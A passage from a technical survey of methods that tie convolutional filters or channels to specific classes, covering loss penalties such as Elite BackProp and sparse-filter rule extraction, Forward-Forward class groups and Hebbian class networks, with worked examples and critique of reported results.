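The most direct response is *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (Farvardin and Chapman, 2026), which argues that assigning filters to classes during training makes the optimisation problem less well-behaved and convergence difficult. This fits the trouble Liang and colleagues had training both paths at once. Farvardin and Chapman's network gives each class a fixed block of $R$ neighbouring filters in the last layer. The class's score is the average of all the values in those $R$ feature maps, divided by the sum of the averages for all classes. The network has no gate through which the label could leak. It also has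 no classifier weights to compensate for an unselective filter, so if the cat maps are as active as the truck maps, the two classes get the same score. However, every class gets the same number of filters and no two classes can share one, a rigidity that the Class-Specific Gate was meant to remove.

An assignment can also be learned without a label-driven gate. *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel–Class Assignment* (Ghader, Kheradpisheh and colleagues, 2026) uses a matrix in which each channel's shares across the classes add up to 1, and applies the whole matrix to every image.

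Other methods compute the gate from the image. *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* (2026) does so for datasets in which a few classes have most of the images. Its gate takes the image's features as input, masks weights in the classifier and is trained with a straight-through estimator. Images of the same class tend to get similar masks even though the gate never receives the label, but the classification loss does not guarantee this. *Modularizing while Training* (2023) tries to enforce it by adding a small mask generator beside each convolutional layer and loss terms for agreement within a class and separation between classes. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) drops the masks and uses loss terms to shape the activations directly, which also works in fully connected layers and adds no parameters.

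## Can a loss function alone assign filters to classes?

A penalty in the loss can tie filters to classes without the label leakage that is a risk with gates. Every image goes through the network in the ordinary way, and training adds a penalty whenever the wrong filters respond to it. The label affects the penalty but never reaches the classifier. The penalty still requires an assignment of filters to classes, which the designer can set in advance or training can base on how strongly each filter already responds. In 2025, assigning filters at random turned out to work about as well.

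### Fixed assignments, for accuracy

To raise accuracy, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Discriminative Features via Label Consistent Neural Network*, assigned every neuron of a late layer to a class before training. In their small example, a layer has seven neurons: two for class 1, three for class 2 and two for class 3. The ideal output for an image of class 2 is then (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0). If $q$ is this ideal pattern and $x$ the layer's actual output, the loss is

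$$L = L_c + \alpha\, \|q - A x\|^2$$

where $L_c$ is the classification loss, $\alpha$ a small weight and $A$ a matrix that the network learns along with everything else. On CIFAR-10, without extra training images made by flipping and cropping, the test error fell from 10.41% to 9.75%. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 62.64% to 68.68%, but the baseline was a copy of GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network, that performed worse than the published original.

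The matrix $A$ weakens the link between neurons and classes. The loss compares the ideal pattern with $Ax$, so the layer itself can stay entangled as long as a linear transformation can disentangle it.

Wang, Morariu and Davis (2016), in *Learning a Discriminative Filter Bank within a CNN for Fine-grained Recognition*, assigned ten filters to each class to tell apart bird species, car models and aircraft, which often differ only in a small detail. Each filter covers one small patch at a time. The network takes each filter's highest response anywhere in the image and averages the ten maxima for a class to get that class's score. A softmax loss on these scores rewards high responses from the correct class's filters. There are no learned weights between the filters and this loss, so the filters themselves have to change. On 200 bird species, adding this loss raised accuracy from 84.4% to 85.8%.

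Training failed when the filters started from random weights, because their outputs could drift towards zero or a constant. The researchers therefore started each filter from typical patches of its own class. Even then, a filter could learn something common to many classes. For example, one of the car filters responded to licence plates.

### One part of one class

In the interpretable CNN of Zhang and colleagues, each filter learns to detect one object part, and filters don't need to be assigned to classes in advance. A filter for cat heads should also stay inactive for every other kind of object.

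For a filter whose feature map has $n \times n$ positions, they define $n^2 + 1$ templates. A positive template describes the ideal map when the part is at one particular position. Its value is highest there, falls to zero about a quarter of the map's width away and reaches its lowest, negative value at half the width. The negative template has that lowest value everywhere, and describes the ideal map for an image without the part. To see how well a feature map $x$ fits a template $T$, one multiplies the two position by position and adds up the products. The exponential of this sum, suitably scaled, gives the probability $p(x|T)$. The filter loss is then the negative mutual information between feature maps and templates:

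$$Loss_f = -\sum_T p(T) \sum_x p(x|T)\, \log \frac{p(x|T)}{p(x)}$$

It splits into a constant and two entropies:

$$Loss_f = -H(T) + H(T'|X) + \sum_x p(T^+, x)\, H(T^+|X = x)$$

Here $X$ stands for the feature maps of the training images, $T^+$ for the positive templates, and $T'$ for the choice between "some positive template" and "the negative template". The last term is low when each map has a single clear peak, so it penalizes a filter for responding to several places at once. The middle term, which Zhang and colleagues call inter-category entropy, penalizes uncertainty about whether a map fits the positive or negative templates, so a filter should respond clearly or not at all. The uncertainty is ln 2, or 0.69, if a map fits both equally well, but only 0.056 if the odds are 99 to 1.

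During training, each filter is assigned to the class whose images activate it most on average. For an image of that class, the gradient pulls the feature map towards the positive template at its current peak. For other images, it pulls the map towards the negative template, which lowers the responses everywhere. No term in the loss guarantees that every class gets a filter. Zhang and colleagues expect accuracy to drop a little when there are many classes and each has only a few filters. With six animal classes, a VGG-16's accuracy rose from 89.7% to 91.6%, though the interpretable version also had an extra convolutional layer.

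Guo and colleagues do not count these filters as class-specific. Their objection fits the formula for the loss, which contains no class label, so a filter that responded sharply to the heads of both cats and dogs could satisfy it. But the objection does not fit the training procedure, which uses each image's label to choose between the positive and negative templates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, a longer version of the work, that the negative template assigns filters to categories. They also assume that no two categories share a part, so a dog's eye and a cat's eye count as different parts.

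The filters are intended to be class-specific and probably are to a fair degree, but how well the method works is less clear. According to the 2019 paper, a filter usually responds much more strongly to its own class, but the strength of the response is still not enough to classify an image. Zhang and colleagues measure how well a filter matches an annotated part and how steadily it stays in the same place on the animal. Both measures use only images from the filter's own class, so neither would reveal a cat filter that also responds to dogs.

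### Elite BackProp: sparing the strongest filters

Parts play no role in the method of Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi (2021), in *Elite BackProp*. It keeps a running total of each filter's average response to each class. The $K$ filters with the highest totals for a class form its elite, and every other filter pays a penalty when it responds to an image of that class:

$$R = \sum_i \sum_{j \notin E_{c_i}} \frac{D_j^{c_i}}{D_{(K)}^{c_i}}\, A_{ij}$$

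where $A_{ij}$ is the average response of filter $j$ to image $i$, $c_i$ is the image's class and $E_{c_i}$ the elite of that class. $D_j^{c_i}$ is the filter's running total for the class, and $D_{(K)}^{c_i}$ that of the weakest elite filter.

Suppose $K = 2$ and the running totals of four filters for cats are 100, 80, 60 and 8. The first two filters form the elite and receive no penalty. The third receives a penalty of 60/80, or 0.75, for each unit of response to a cat, and the fourth receives 0.1. The penalty is highest for the filters closest to the elite, which widens the gap between the elite and the rest. The formula does not reward the elite filters for responding. They keep responding because the network needs some way to recognise the class.

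A network could also lower the penalty by shrinking all the responses and enlarging the next layer's weights to compensate. Kasioumis and colleagues recommend penalizing those weights too, although this made no significant difference in their preliminary tests.

Elite BackProp limits how many filters each class uses, but a filter can belong to the elite of several classes. Kasioumis and colleagues intended this. One of their datasets has photos of forest roads, highways and streets, and because trees appear in all three, they preferred one shared tree filter to three separate ones. Before training with Elite BackProp, one filter responded to trees, roads and cyclists. Afterwards it responded to trees, mostly on forest roads.

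### From active filters to rules

If only a few filters matter for each class, one can try to write down the network's decisions as rules. Kasioumis and colleagues call a filter active when its response is more than one standard deviation above its mean. Each image then becomes a list of ones and zeros, and a decision tree learns to predict the network's answer from the list. A path through the tree can be read as a rule such as "if filters A and C are active and B is not, the image shows a highway".

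On the road photos, the tree for a standard network was 79.0% accurate and used 44 filters. With Elite BackProp, the tree was 84.5% accurate and used only 12. The network itself reached about 89%. On six animal classes, Elite BackProp raised the tree's accuracy from 57.2% to 71.5%, still far below the network's 89.2%. A method that keeps only the strongest responses in a layer, regardless of class, reached 70.4% on the animals, but its tree needed 48 filters instead of 26. On that dataset, the main benefit of choosing filters by class was a smaller tree.

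*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) replaced the tree with FOLD-SE-M, an algorithm that learns rules with exceptions. For example, an image belongs to class 2 if filter 54 is active and filter 3 is not, unless an exception defined by another rule applies. The rules replace every layer after the last convolutional one and produce the classification themselves. A separate procedure compares each filter's strongest responses with images in which people have labelled every object, so that "filter 52" can be renamed "bathtub".

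The tests of Elite BackProp used seven datasets: six sets of two to ten scenes, such as bathrooms and bedrooms, and one of 43 German traffic signs. The networks averaged 90% accuracy. Rules from a standard network averaged 75% and had 120 conditions in total, counting every appearance of a filter. With Elite BackProp, the rules averaged 78% and had 36 conditions. They were much shorter, but still about 12 points less accurate than the networks.

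### Training the outputs to be zeros and ones

Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, blame the remaining loss on rounding. A filter's response can take any positive value, and an ordinary classifier uses the exact value. The rules only see whether it is above a threshold. If the network never trained with that threshold in mind, many responses may lie close to it, and rounding them throws away useful information. Their remedy is a loss that pushes responses away from the threshold during training. It works as follows:

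1. For each class, choose $K$ filters that should be active. Padalkar and colleagues used 5 for the small datasets and 20 for those with 10 and 43 classes.
2. For each filter, calculate the size of its feature map for every training image, as the square root of the sum of its squared values. Set the threshold $t_j$ at 0.6 times the mean size plus 0.7 times the standard deviation.
3. During training, subtract the threshold from the size of each feature map and apply the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
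4. Compare the result with a target, which is 1 if the filter is among the $K$ chosen for the image's class and 0 otherwise.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to

$$s_{nj} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\|f_{nj}\|_2 - t_j)}}$$

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = -\frac{1}{NF} \sum_{n,j} \Big[ y_{nj} \log s_{nj} + (1 - y_{nj}) \log (1 - s_{nj}) \Big]$$

where $f_{nj}$ is the feature map of filter $j$ for image $n$, $y_{nj}$ is the target, and $N$ and $F$ are the numbers of images and filters. This is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no questions, applied to each filter separately. The total loss is the ordinary classification loss plus five times this one.

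If a filter has a threshold of 4, a feature map of size 6 gives a sigmoid of 0.88, and one of size 1 gives 0.05. If the first map comes from an image in one of the filter's classes and the second does not, both values are close to their targets of 1 and 0, and the loss is small. A map of size 4.1 would give 0.52, which rounds to 1, but the loss is high whichever target applies. After training, FOLD-SE-M learns its rules from the sigmoid values rounded to 0 or 1.

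Padalkar and colleagues compared five strategies, each using a VGG-16 initialized with ImageNet weights and trained for 100 epochs. The table shows averages over the same seven datasets, with five runs on each.

| Training | Accuracy of the rules | Conditions in the rules | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite BackProp (baseline) | 78% | 36 | 90% |
| 1. Ordinary training for 50 epochs, then the most active filters | 77% | 30 | 90% |
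| 2. The most active filters from the start | 86% | 24 | 89% |
| 3. Random filters | 87% | 17 | 90% |
| 4. Random filters, no classification loss | 79% | 14 | 26% |
| 5. Random filters, no thresholds | 61% | 12 | 81% |

The fifth strategy shows why the thresholds are necessary. The size of a feature map is never negative, so without a threshold to subtract, the sigmoid is never below 0.5 and the loss cannot push an unwanted filter close to 0. On ten scenes, the rules were right only 8% of the time, no better than guessing.

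### Why random filters did well

Surprisingly, picking filters at random beat picking those that already respond to a class. Padalkar and colleagues suggest that this is because the ImageNet weights come from ordinary training, so the filters that respond most strongly at the start may not be the best ones for the new loss. By the same reasoning, the first strategy's extra 50 epochs of ordinary training would make the problem worse. But that strategy also used the new loss for only 50 epochs, half as many as the others, and this alone might explain its poor result.

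Another reason may be that the informed choice ranks filters by how strongly they respond to a class, without checking whether they respond to other classes too. A filter that responds to every indoor scene could be among the top five for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens. Its target would then be 1 for all three, which would not help tell them apart. Random choice rarely has this problem, since two classes that each draw 5 of 512 filters have only about a 5% chance of sharing any. Padalkar and colleagues do not report how much the informed choices overlapped, so this is a guess. Overlap should also do most harm among similar rooms, yet the informed choice gave better accuracy on the sets of five and ten rooms (78% versus 75%, and 63% versus 61%), which counts against this explanation.

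Random choice was more accurate on five of the seven datasets, but only by about a point on average. Its clearer advantage is that it produces shorter rules. These results suggest that the choice hardly matters for accuracy, since training with the loss can make a filter respond to nearly any class.

Only the assignment of filters to classes was random here. In the filter bank of Wang and colleagues, the filters' weights were random, which may be why training failed there but not here.

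Random assignment also does not give every filter a single class. The 43 traffic signs with 20 filters each require 860 assignments, but the layer has only 512 filters. If each class draws its filters independently, about half of the filters end up with two or more classes and nearly a fifth with none. The combination of active filters then identifies a traffic sign. Two signs share fewer than one of their 20 filters on average, so the combinations are still easy to tell apart.

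### Rules from a network that cannot classify

In the fourth strategy, Padalkar and colleagues left out the classification loss. The network's predictions were then about as accurate as guessing, because its last layers were untrained. The rules, which bypass those layers, still averaged 79% accuracy, slightly more than the Elite BackProp baseline, with fewer than half as many conditions. The top filters in the rules for bathrooms responded to toilets and sinks, those for bedrooms to beds, and those for kitchens to stoves and cabinets.

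The sparsity loss also uses the labels, which makes this result less surprising. It gives each class a pattern of active and inactive filters and trains the network to produce its class's pattern for every image. This is already a form of classification, so the rule learner only has to match patterns to classes. Jiang and colleagues found something similar in 2016, when they trained a network only to match its ideal patterns and then classified each new example by the training examples with the most similar outputs. On video frames of human actions, this method reached 80.1%, compared with 77.5% for ordinary training.

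Padalkar and colleagues attribute their result to the sparsity loss separating the filters better when the classification loss doesn't constrain it. That may explain why the rules were shorter, but not why accuracy was 8 points lower than with both losses, and 13 points lower on ten scenes. The classification loss evidently helps the filters learn features that they don't learn from the fixed patterns alone.

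### How much of the gain is real?

The 2025 comparison has no standard network, so it cannot show how good the rules would have been without any attempt to specialise the filters. The 75% from 2024 is the nearest substitute, but the learning rate in 2025 was ten times higher. For the ten scenes, the 2024 rules also came from only the tenth of the training images that the network was most confident about, whereas the 2025 rules came from all of them.

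The same problem affects the Elite BackProp baseline. Its reported accuracies and rule lengths are identical in 2024 and 2025 on all seven datasets, so the 2025 figures appear to be the old results rather than new runs under the new settings. Part of the nine-point gain could therefore come from the settings. The first strategy is some evidence against this, because it used the new settings and still did no better than the baseline, with the same 44% on ten scenes. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

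Padalkar and colleagues also report that the rules come within 3 points of the network's accuracy on average, but the gap varies widely between datasets. With random filters, the rules were slightly more accurate than the network on the four smallest sets of scenes. On five rooms they reached 75% and the network 85%, and on ten rooms 61% and 69%. The number of classes can't be the whole reason, because on 43 traffic signs the rules reached 95% and the network 98%. Traffic signs are designed to look different from each other, while a hotel room has similar furniture to a bedroom. On the ten rooms, the rules and the network gave the same answer only 63% of the time, so the rules are a poor guide to the network's answers.

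Researchers have since extended rule extraction to vision transformers, which have no filters of this kind and combine information from the whole image. *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) adds a layer whose outputs are trained to be nearly zero or one, and reports accuracy 5.14% better than a standard transformer's. Most work of this type is still on convolutional networks, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026).

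### A network for each class

Training a separate network for each class also avoids the question of which filters belong to which class. *Distributed Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Sun, 2026) describes a small network with four convolutional layers, the last of which has eight filters or only one. The output vector should fall within a small region away from zero for images of the network's class and be zero for other images, so its length indicates whether the object is present. The version with eight filters has about 149,000 parameters, compared with 3.1 million for a ten-class network of similar design.

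Sun trained the network to recognise cars, with birds and cats as the other classes. To test what it had learned, Sun froze the convolutional layers of the one-filter version and trained new layers on top. These learned to tell cars from birds but not cats from birds. Sun calls this proof of a theorem that the network extracts only features of cars. One experiment cannot prove that, but it does show that the filter had kept little or nothing that distinguishes cats from birds, the two classes it was trained to ignore.

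On new photos, the eight-filter network apparently recognised 787 of 800 cars and mistook 175 of 1,600 birds and cats for cars. Sun's table has the counts of missed cars and false detections the other way round, but its totals then do not match the number of test images, so its precision and recall figures seem to be swapped as well.

The choice of classes made the task easy. Sun states that the method needs training classes with no similar features, and cars have little in common with birds or cats. When given trucks, which were not in its training data, the network treated them like cars. Sun counts this as successful generalisation, but it would be a serious fault in a system that had to tell cars from trucks. Sun did not combine several of these networks into one classifier or compare their accuracy with that of a standard network. Others cannot easily do so, because Sun has released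 only a trained network and withheld the formula for the loss, partly because it is not patented.

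## Can every layer, and not only the last, have filters dedicated to classes?

Most of the methods so far do not dedicate early-layer filters to classes, because those layers detect features, such as edges, that many classes share. Since 2023, however, several researchers have assigned channels to classes in every layer. They mainly wanted to train networks without backpropagation, and making the networks easier to interpret was at most a side benefit.

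Backpropagation, the standard way to train a network, measures the error at the output, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed. *Mono-Forward* (Gong, Li and Abdulla, 2025) gives two common reasons for seeking an alternative: backpropagation takes a lot of memory, and the brain probably does not learn this way. Without backpropagation, an early layer gets no information about the final error, so it needs its own measure of success. If the layer's channels are assigned to classes, that measure can be whether its cat channels respond more than its other channels to a photo of a cat.

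Most of this work builds on the Forward-Forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in December 2022. It runs each training image through the network twice, once with the correct label written into the input and once with a wrong one. Each layer adjusts its own weights to make the sum of its squared outputs, its "goodness", high for the correct label and low for the wrong one. To classify a new image, the network tries every label and picks the one with the highest goodness. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes this as training a series of networks with one hidden layer each, whose output weights are fixed instead of learned. In Hinton's version the output weights are all equal, so each layer has only one score.

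### A group of channels for each class

Papachristodoulou, Kyrkou and colleagues (2023), in *Convolutional Channel-wise Competitive Learning for the Forward-Forward Algorithm*, gave each layer a score for every class. They divide a layer's channels into equal groups, one per class. If each group has $S$ channels and each feature map has $H \times W$ positions, the score of class $j$ for image $n$ is the group's mean squared activation:

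$$G_{n,j} = \frac{1}{SHW} \sum_{s,h,w} Y_{n,j,s,h,w}^2$$

The layer's loss is the cross-entropy after a softmax over these scores:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \log \frac{\exp(G_{n,y_n})}{\sum_j \exp(G_{n,j})}$$

where $y_n$ is the correct class. If the cat, dog and truck groups score 2, 1 and 0.5 on a cat photo, the layer gives "cat" a probability of 63%. It can reduce its loss by making the cat group more active or the other groups less active. One pass gives the scores for all classes, so training no longer needs images with wrong labels.

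The network alternates between ordinary and grouped layers. In an ordinary layer, each channel receives input from all the previous layer's channels. In a grouped layer, the cat channels, for example, receive input only from the previous layer's cat channels. The CIFAR-10 version has four layers with 20, 80, 240 and 480 channels, or between 2 and 48 per class.

The network with class groups classified 78.11% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 86.37% for the same architecture trained with backpropagation. The 78.11% result depended on an extra classifier trained on the last layer's outputs. Predicting directly from the class groups gave 72.75% accuracy, and replacing the grouped layers with ordinary ones raised this to 74.99%. Isolating the classes therefore did not improve accuracy, but it reduced the number of parameters from 1.5 million to about 590,000 when both versions had the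 extra classifier.

### Keeping one layer's answer out of the next

A deeper version of the network did worse. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeeperForward*, reran the method with 14 layers and got 75.28%. They attribute this to each layer passing on which group was most active. If the cat group is the most active in one layer, the next layer can reach a low loss by copying that result without learning anything new. The batch normalisation that Papachristodoulou and colleagues used between layers doesn't remove this information, because it works over a whole batch of images and not on each image separately.

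Sun and colleagues made two changes. They score each group by its mean activation, without squaring. They also normalise each group's outputs before the layer passes them on, by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the cat group's outputs are 10, 12 and 14 and the truck group's are 0, 2 and 4, their scores are 12 and 2, but after normalisation both groups become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The next layer can use the pattern within each group, but normalisation has removed the information about which group scored higher.

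They also argue that the mean lets inactive neurons keep learning, because the gradient of a squared output is zero when the output is zero. This is not quite right for an ordinary ReLU, whose slope is zero for negative inputs, so an inactive neuron learns nothing from that image with either score. But squaring does weaken the gradient for neurons with small outputs, and in practice the new design left far fewer neurons inactive, especially in early layers.

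A 17-layer network with these changes reached 86.22% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.38% for the same network with squared scores and Hinton's normalisation. Without the shortcuts that carry feature maps past some of the layers, accuracy was 81.16%. Deeper networks were less accurate, with 85.43% at 33 layers and 83.06% at 100.

On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 53.09%, compared with 58.01% with backpropagation. The first layer has 100 channels, so each of the 100 classes gets only one. Tripling the number of channels in every layer raised accuracy to 60.28%, but the researchers did not report a result for backpropagation at that width.

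### Broad classes first

Papachristodoulou and colleagues relaxed the assignment for CIFAR-100 by training the early blocks on 20 broad superclasses and only the last block on all 100 classes. Yao, Chen and Kuo (2026) generalized this in *HCL-FF*. They keep a fixed group of channels for each class, but in early layers the loss uses the average score of several related classes. If cats and dogs belong to the same superclass and their groups score 3 and 1, the superclass scores 2. It would also score 2 if the groups scored 1 and 3, so the loss doesn't stop an early "cat" channel from responding to dogs. The superclasses get smaller with depth, and the last layer has to distinguish every class. The method finds related classes by clustering their weights in a classifier trained on an earlier version of the network.

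Yao and colleagues added a second loss because normalisation in DeeperForward removed much of the useful information from the features along with the scores. When they trained a simple linear classifier on that network's last-layer features for CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 84.46% before normalisation and 76.93% after. The second loss makes the normalised features of images from the same class more alike and those of different classes less alike. In the same test, their own network's features gave 91.93% before normalisation and 91.91% after.

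With strong data augmentation (random cropping, flipping and colour changes), DeeperForward reached 54.65% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Using only superclasses raised this to 61.61%, and using only the loss on normalised features raised it to 63.77%. On CIFAR-10, using only superclasses lowered accuracy from 88.80% to 88.20%. Training early layers to separate all the classes evidently does more harm when there are many classes.

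### Learning which channels serve which class

Ghader and colleagues replace the fixed groups with the matrix mentioned earlier, in which each channel's shares across the classes add up to 1. Every layer has its own matrix $M$. For each channel $i$ it starts from random numbers $U_{i,j}$, one per class, and a softmax turns them into shares:

$$M_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(U_{i,j})}{\sum_{k}\exp(U_{i,k})}, \qquad G_j = \sum_i a_i M_{i,j}$$

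The score $G_j$ of a class is the sum of the channels' activities $a_i$, each weighted by the channel's share for that class. Each $a_i$ combines the mean of the channel's feature map with the difference between its highest and lowest values. If two channels have activities of 4 and 1, and their shares for cat, dog and truck are (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the scores are 3.3 for cat, 0.7 for dog and 1.0 for truck. Unlike a gate matrix, $M$ affects only the scores, not the feature maps passed to the next layer.

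Two further terms push the channels to specialise:

$$L = L_{CE} + 0.01\, L_{ent} + 0.001\, L_{ortho}$$

$$L_{ent} = -\frac{1}{J}\sum_{i,j} M_{i,j}\log M_{i,j}, \qquad L_{ortho} = \|\hat M^\top \hat M - I\|_F^2$$

The entropy term is smallest when each channel gives its whole share to one class. Ghader and colleagues once credit the gain from this term to "entropy maximization", but training minimises the entropy. In the orthogonality term, $\hat M$ is the matrix with each column scaled to length 1, and $J$ is the number of classes. This term grows when two classes use the same channels. Both terms favour channels that serve only one class, even though one argument for learning the assignment was that classes could share features.

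To classify an image, the network adds up the scores from all layers, giving more weight to layers that did well on held-out images:

$$\alpha^{(l)} = \frac{\exp(-L_{val}^{(l)})}{\sum_k \exp(-L_{val}^{(k)})}$$

Two layers with validation losses of 0.5 and 1.5, for example, would get weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

With 17 layers, the method reached 89.37% on CIFAR-10, about three percentage points more than DeeperForward. It also beat the full-width DeeperForward with fewer channels. The four-layer version needed half as many, scoring 81.85% to DeeperForward's 79.49%. The 14- and 17-layer versions needed about 60%, so the paper's general claim of a 50% reduction is slightly overstated.

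The extra loss terms and the layer weighting account for little of the improvement, since they raised the four-layer network's result only from 84.01% to 84.59%. Most of the gain must come from the matrix or from two changes made at the same time, a new measure of channel activity and normalisation of each channel instead of each group. Ghader and colleagues did not test these changes separately, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from learning the assignment.

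### Are learned groups better than fixed ones?

The next table compares 17-layer networks of similar design, with backpropagation for reference. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photos in 200 classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups (DeeperForward) | 86.22% | 53.09% | 35.95% or 41.36% |
| Learned assignment | 89.37% | 63.52% | 49.87% |
| Fixed groups, broad classes first, no strong augmentation | 88.44% | 65.22% | not reported |
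| Fixed groups, broad classes first, strong augmentation | 91.68% | 70.09% | 48.46% |
| Backpropagation, as run by Yao and colleagues | 93.98% | 76.72% | 64.40% |

Learned assignment clearly beats the fixed groups of DeeperForward. But without strong augmentation, fixed groups that separate broad classes first do only slightly worse than learned assignment on CIFAR-10, and slightly better on CIFAR-100. The comparison is rough because the second loss used by Yao and colleagues contributes to their results, and they trained for 1,000 epochs, while Ghader and colleagues show 150. It still suggests that fixed groups can work if early layers do not have to separate every class.

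Results also depend heavily on the settings. Yao and colleagues and Ghader and colleagues each tried to reproduce DeeperForward on Tiny ImageNet, and their figures differ by more than five points. Ghader and colleagues took their backpropagation figures, 70.70% on CIFAR-100 and 61.8% on Tiny ImageNet, from other papers that used different networks, so the gap they report is less reliable than the one in the table.

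Learned assignment has a clearer advantage when there are many classes. Fixed groups need at least one channel per class in every layer, so a network for ImageNet needs at least 1,000 channels even in its first layer. *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (2025) calls this impractical and does not tie the number of channels to the number of classes. A learned matrix can have fewer channels than classes, but then classes have to share channels, which the orthogonality term penalises. None of the class-group networks here was tested on ImageNet.

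### Learning without gradients

The methods above don't send errors from layer to layer, but each layer still calculates gradients of its own loss. *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (Loverich, 2026) uses no gradients. Its Hebbian learning rule changes a connection according to the product of the activities at its two ends, so connections between units that are active together grow stronger.

In Loverich's CIFAR-10 network, each of the three convolutional layers has 128 filters for every class. At each position in the image, the filters of a class compete, and only the eight with the largest outputs, positive or negative, keep them. The rest are set to zero. The score of class $k$ is the mean squared output of the surviving filters, added up over the layers:

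$$S_k = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{P_l K_l} \sum_{p,j} \big(h^k_{l,p,j}\big)^2$$

where $P_l$ is the number of positions in layer $l$, $K_l$ the number of survivors per class at each position, and $h$ a filter's output after the competition. Training then compares the score of the correct class, $S_y$, with the highest score of any wrong class, $S_r$:

$$\gamma = \frac{S_y - S_r}{S_y + S_r}$$

If the prediction is correct and this margin is at least 0.05, the network skips the image. For example, if a cat photo scores 5.4 for cat and 4.6 for truck, the margin is 0.08 and the network does not change. If the scores are 5.2 and 4.8, the margin is 0.04, so the network learns from the photo even though its prediction was correct. The active filters of the correct class then get a sign $s$ of +1, those of the strongest wrong class get −1, and all other filters do not change. The signs are the same in every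 layer. All layers therefore share one measure of success, which depends on the whole network, but no error is backpropagated.

For a connection with weight $w$, input $u$ and filter output $h$, one version of the update is

$$w^+ = w + \eta D - \eta h^2 w, \qquad D = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(0.125\,m + 0.875\,s\,u\,h)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $m$ a running average of earlier signed products and $d$ the number of inputs. Take a filter with four inputs and no history, so that $d = 4$ and $m = 0$, and let $u = 2$, $h = 1$, $w = 0.4$ and $\eta = 0.01$. If the filter belongs to the correct class, $D$ is 0.5 and the weight becomes 0.4 + 0.005 − 0.004 = 0.401. If it belongs to the strongest wrong class, $D$ is −0.5 and the weight becomes 0.391. The last term keeps weights from growing without limit. At these activities, even a positive update would shrink any weight above 0.5.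 In a convolutional layer, the rule averages the products and the squared outputs over all positions where the filter's output is not zero.

Loverich's method reached about 98.2% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using fully connected layers, and 80.7% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result is better than Papachristodoulou and colleagues' 78.11%, but Loverich's network has 55.7 million weights, almost a hundred times as many as theirs. Loverich did not train the same network with backpropagation, so the learning rule's effect on accuracy is unknown.

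### What the class assignment costs

To separate the cost of assigning channels from the cost of giving up backpropagation, one needs a network that trains layer by layer without class groups. Gong and colleagues built one. Each layer has its own linear classifier, with weights that can take any value, and learns from that classifier's loss alone. The results for four-layer networks on CIFAR-10 are:

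| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation, no class groups | 86.22% |
| Layer by layer, free classifier | 84.97% |
| Layer by layer, learned assignment | 84.59% |
| Layer by layer, fixed groups, mean activation | 79.49% |
| Layer by layer, fixed groups, squared activation | 78.11% |

Training without backpropagation lowered accuracy by little more than a point here, and learned assignment lowered it almost no further. Fixed groups lowered it by another five to seven points. These are rough estimates because only the first two rows come from the same architecture, while the others differ in width and other settings. A cleaner test would train class groups in every layer with backpropagation, which none of these papers did.

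On CIFAR-100, by contrast, Gong and colleagues' network, which has no class groups, reached 70.37% with backpropagation and 63.28% with layer-by-layer training, a loss of about seven points. Yao and colleagues' network, which has class groups, was also about seven points behind backpropagation. With many classes, then, most of the remaining loss may come from local training, provided that early layers only have to separate broad classes.

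In convolutional networks, the free classifier's weights can take up so much memory that the method needs more memory than backpropagation. Fixed class groups avoid this because they need no classifier weights.

### Do the early channels specialise?

None of the papers on class groups reports a class selectivity index, a mutual information score or the accuracy after removing a class's channels. The best evidence comes from Loverich, who classified CIFAR-10 images using the scores of one layer at a time. Accuracy was 11.19% with the first layer, barely better than guessing, 32.56% with the second and 72.01% with the third. The first layer's filters had assigned classes throughout training, but as a group they hardly favoured them, so assigning a class to a filter does not prove that the filter detects it. However, the rule trains the sum of the layers' scores, so it never required the first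 layer to classify images alone.

Figures in two other papers are consistent with this. In Papachristodoulou and colleagues' feature maps for a few handwritten digits, the correct group is clearly the most active only in the last two of four layers. In Yao and colleagues' example from CIFAR-10, several groups respond at layers 4 and 8, and the response concentrates on the correct class at layers 12 and 16.

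A group that classifies well may still contain unselective filters. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so adding one filter that responds equally to all images to every group would not change the probabilities. The loss rewards selective groups, so only tests of individual filters could show whether each filter is selective.

Assigning channels to classes in every layer does not give each class its own path through the network, because a cat channel in an ordinary convolutional layer can take input from the previous layer's truck channels. Papachristodoulou and colleagues use grouped layers that prevent this, but the ordinary layers between the grouped ones mix the classes again.

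## Do networks that choose a route for each image send each class its own way?

Networks that choose a route for each image often send related classes along similar routes in their late layers, but they rarely give each class its own route unless training rewards it. Most of their designers wanted to save computation. When a photo shows a truck, for example, the network can skip the filters that tell dog breeds apart. But routes don't have to follow classes to save computation, and a gate that chooses filters by the colour of the background may save just as much.

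### How an image sets its own gates

The Class-Specific Gate looks up its gates by the true label, whereas these networks compute them from the image. Ehteshami Bejnordi, Blankevoort and Welling (2019), in *Batch-Shaping for Learning Conditional Channel Gated Networks*, added a small gating module to each block of a ResNet. A ResNet block computes an update and adds it to its own input:

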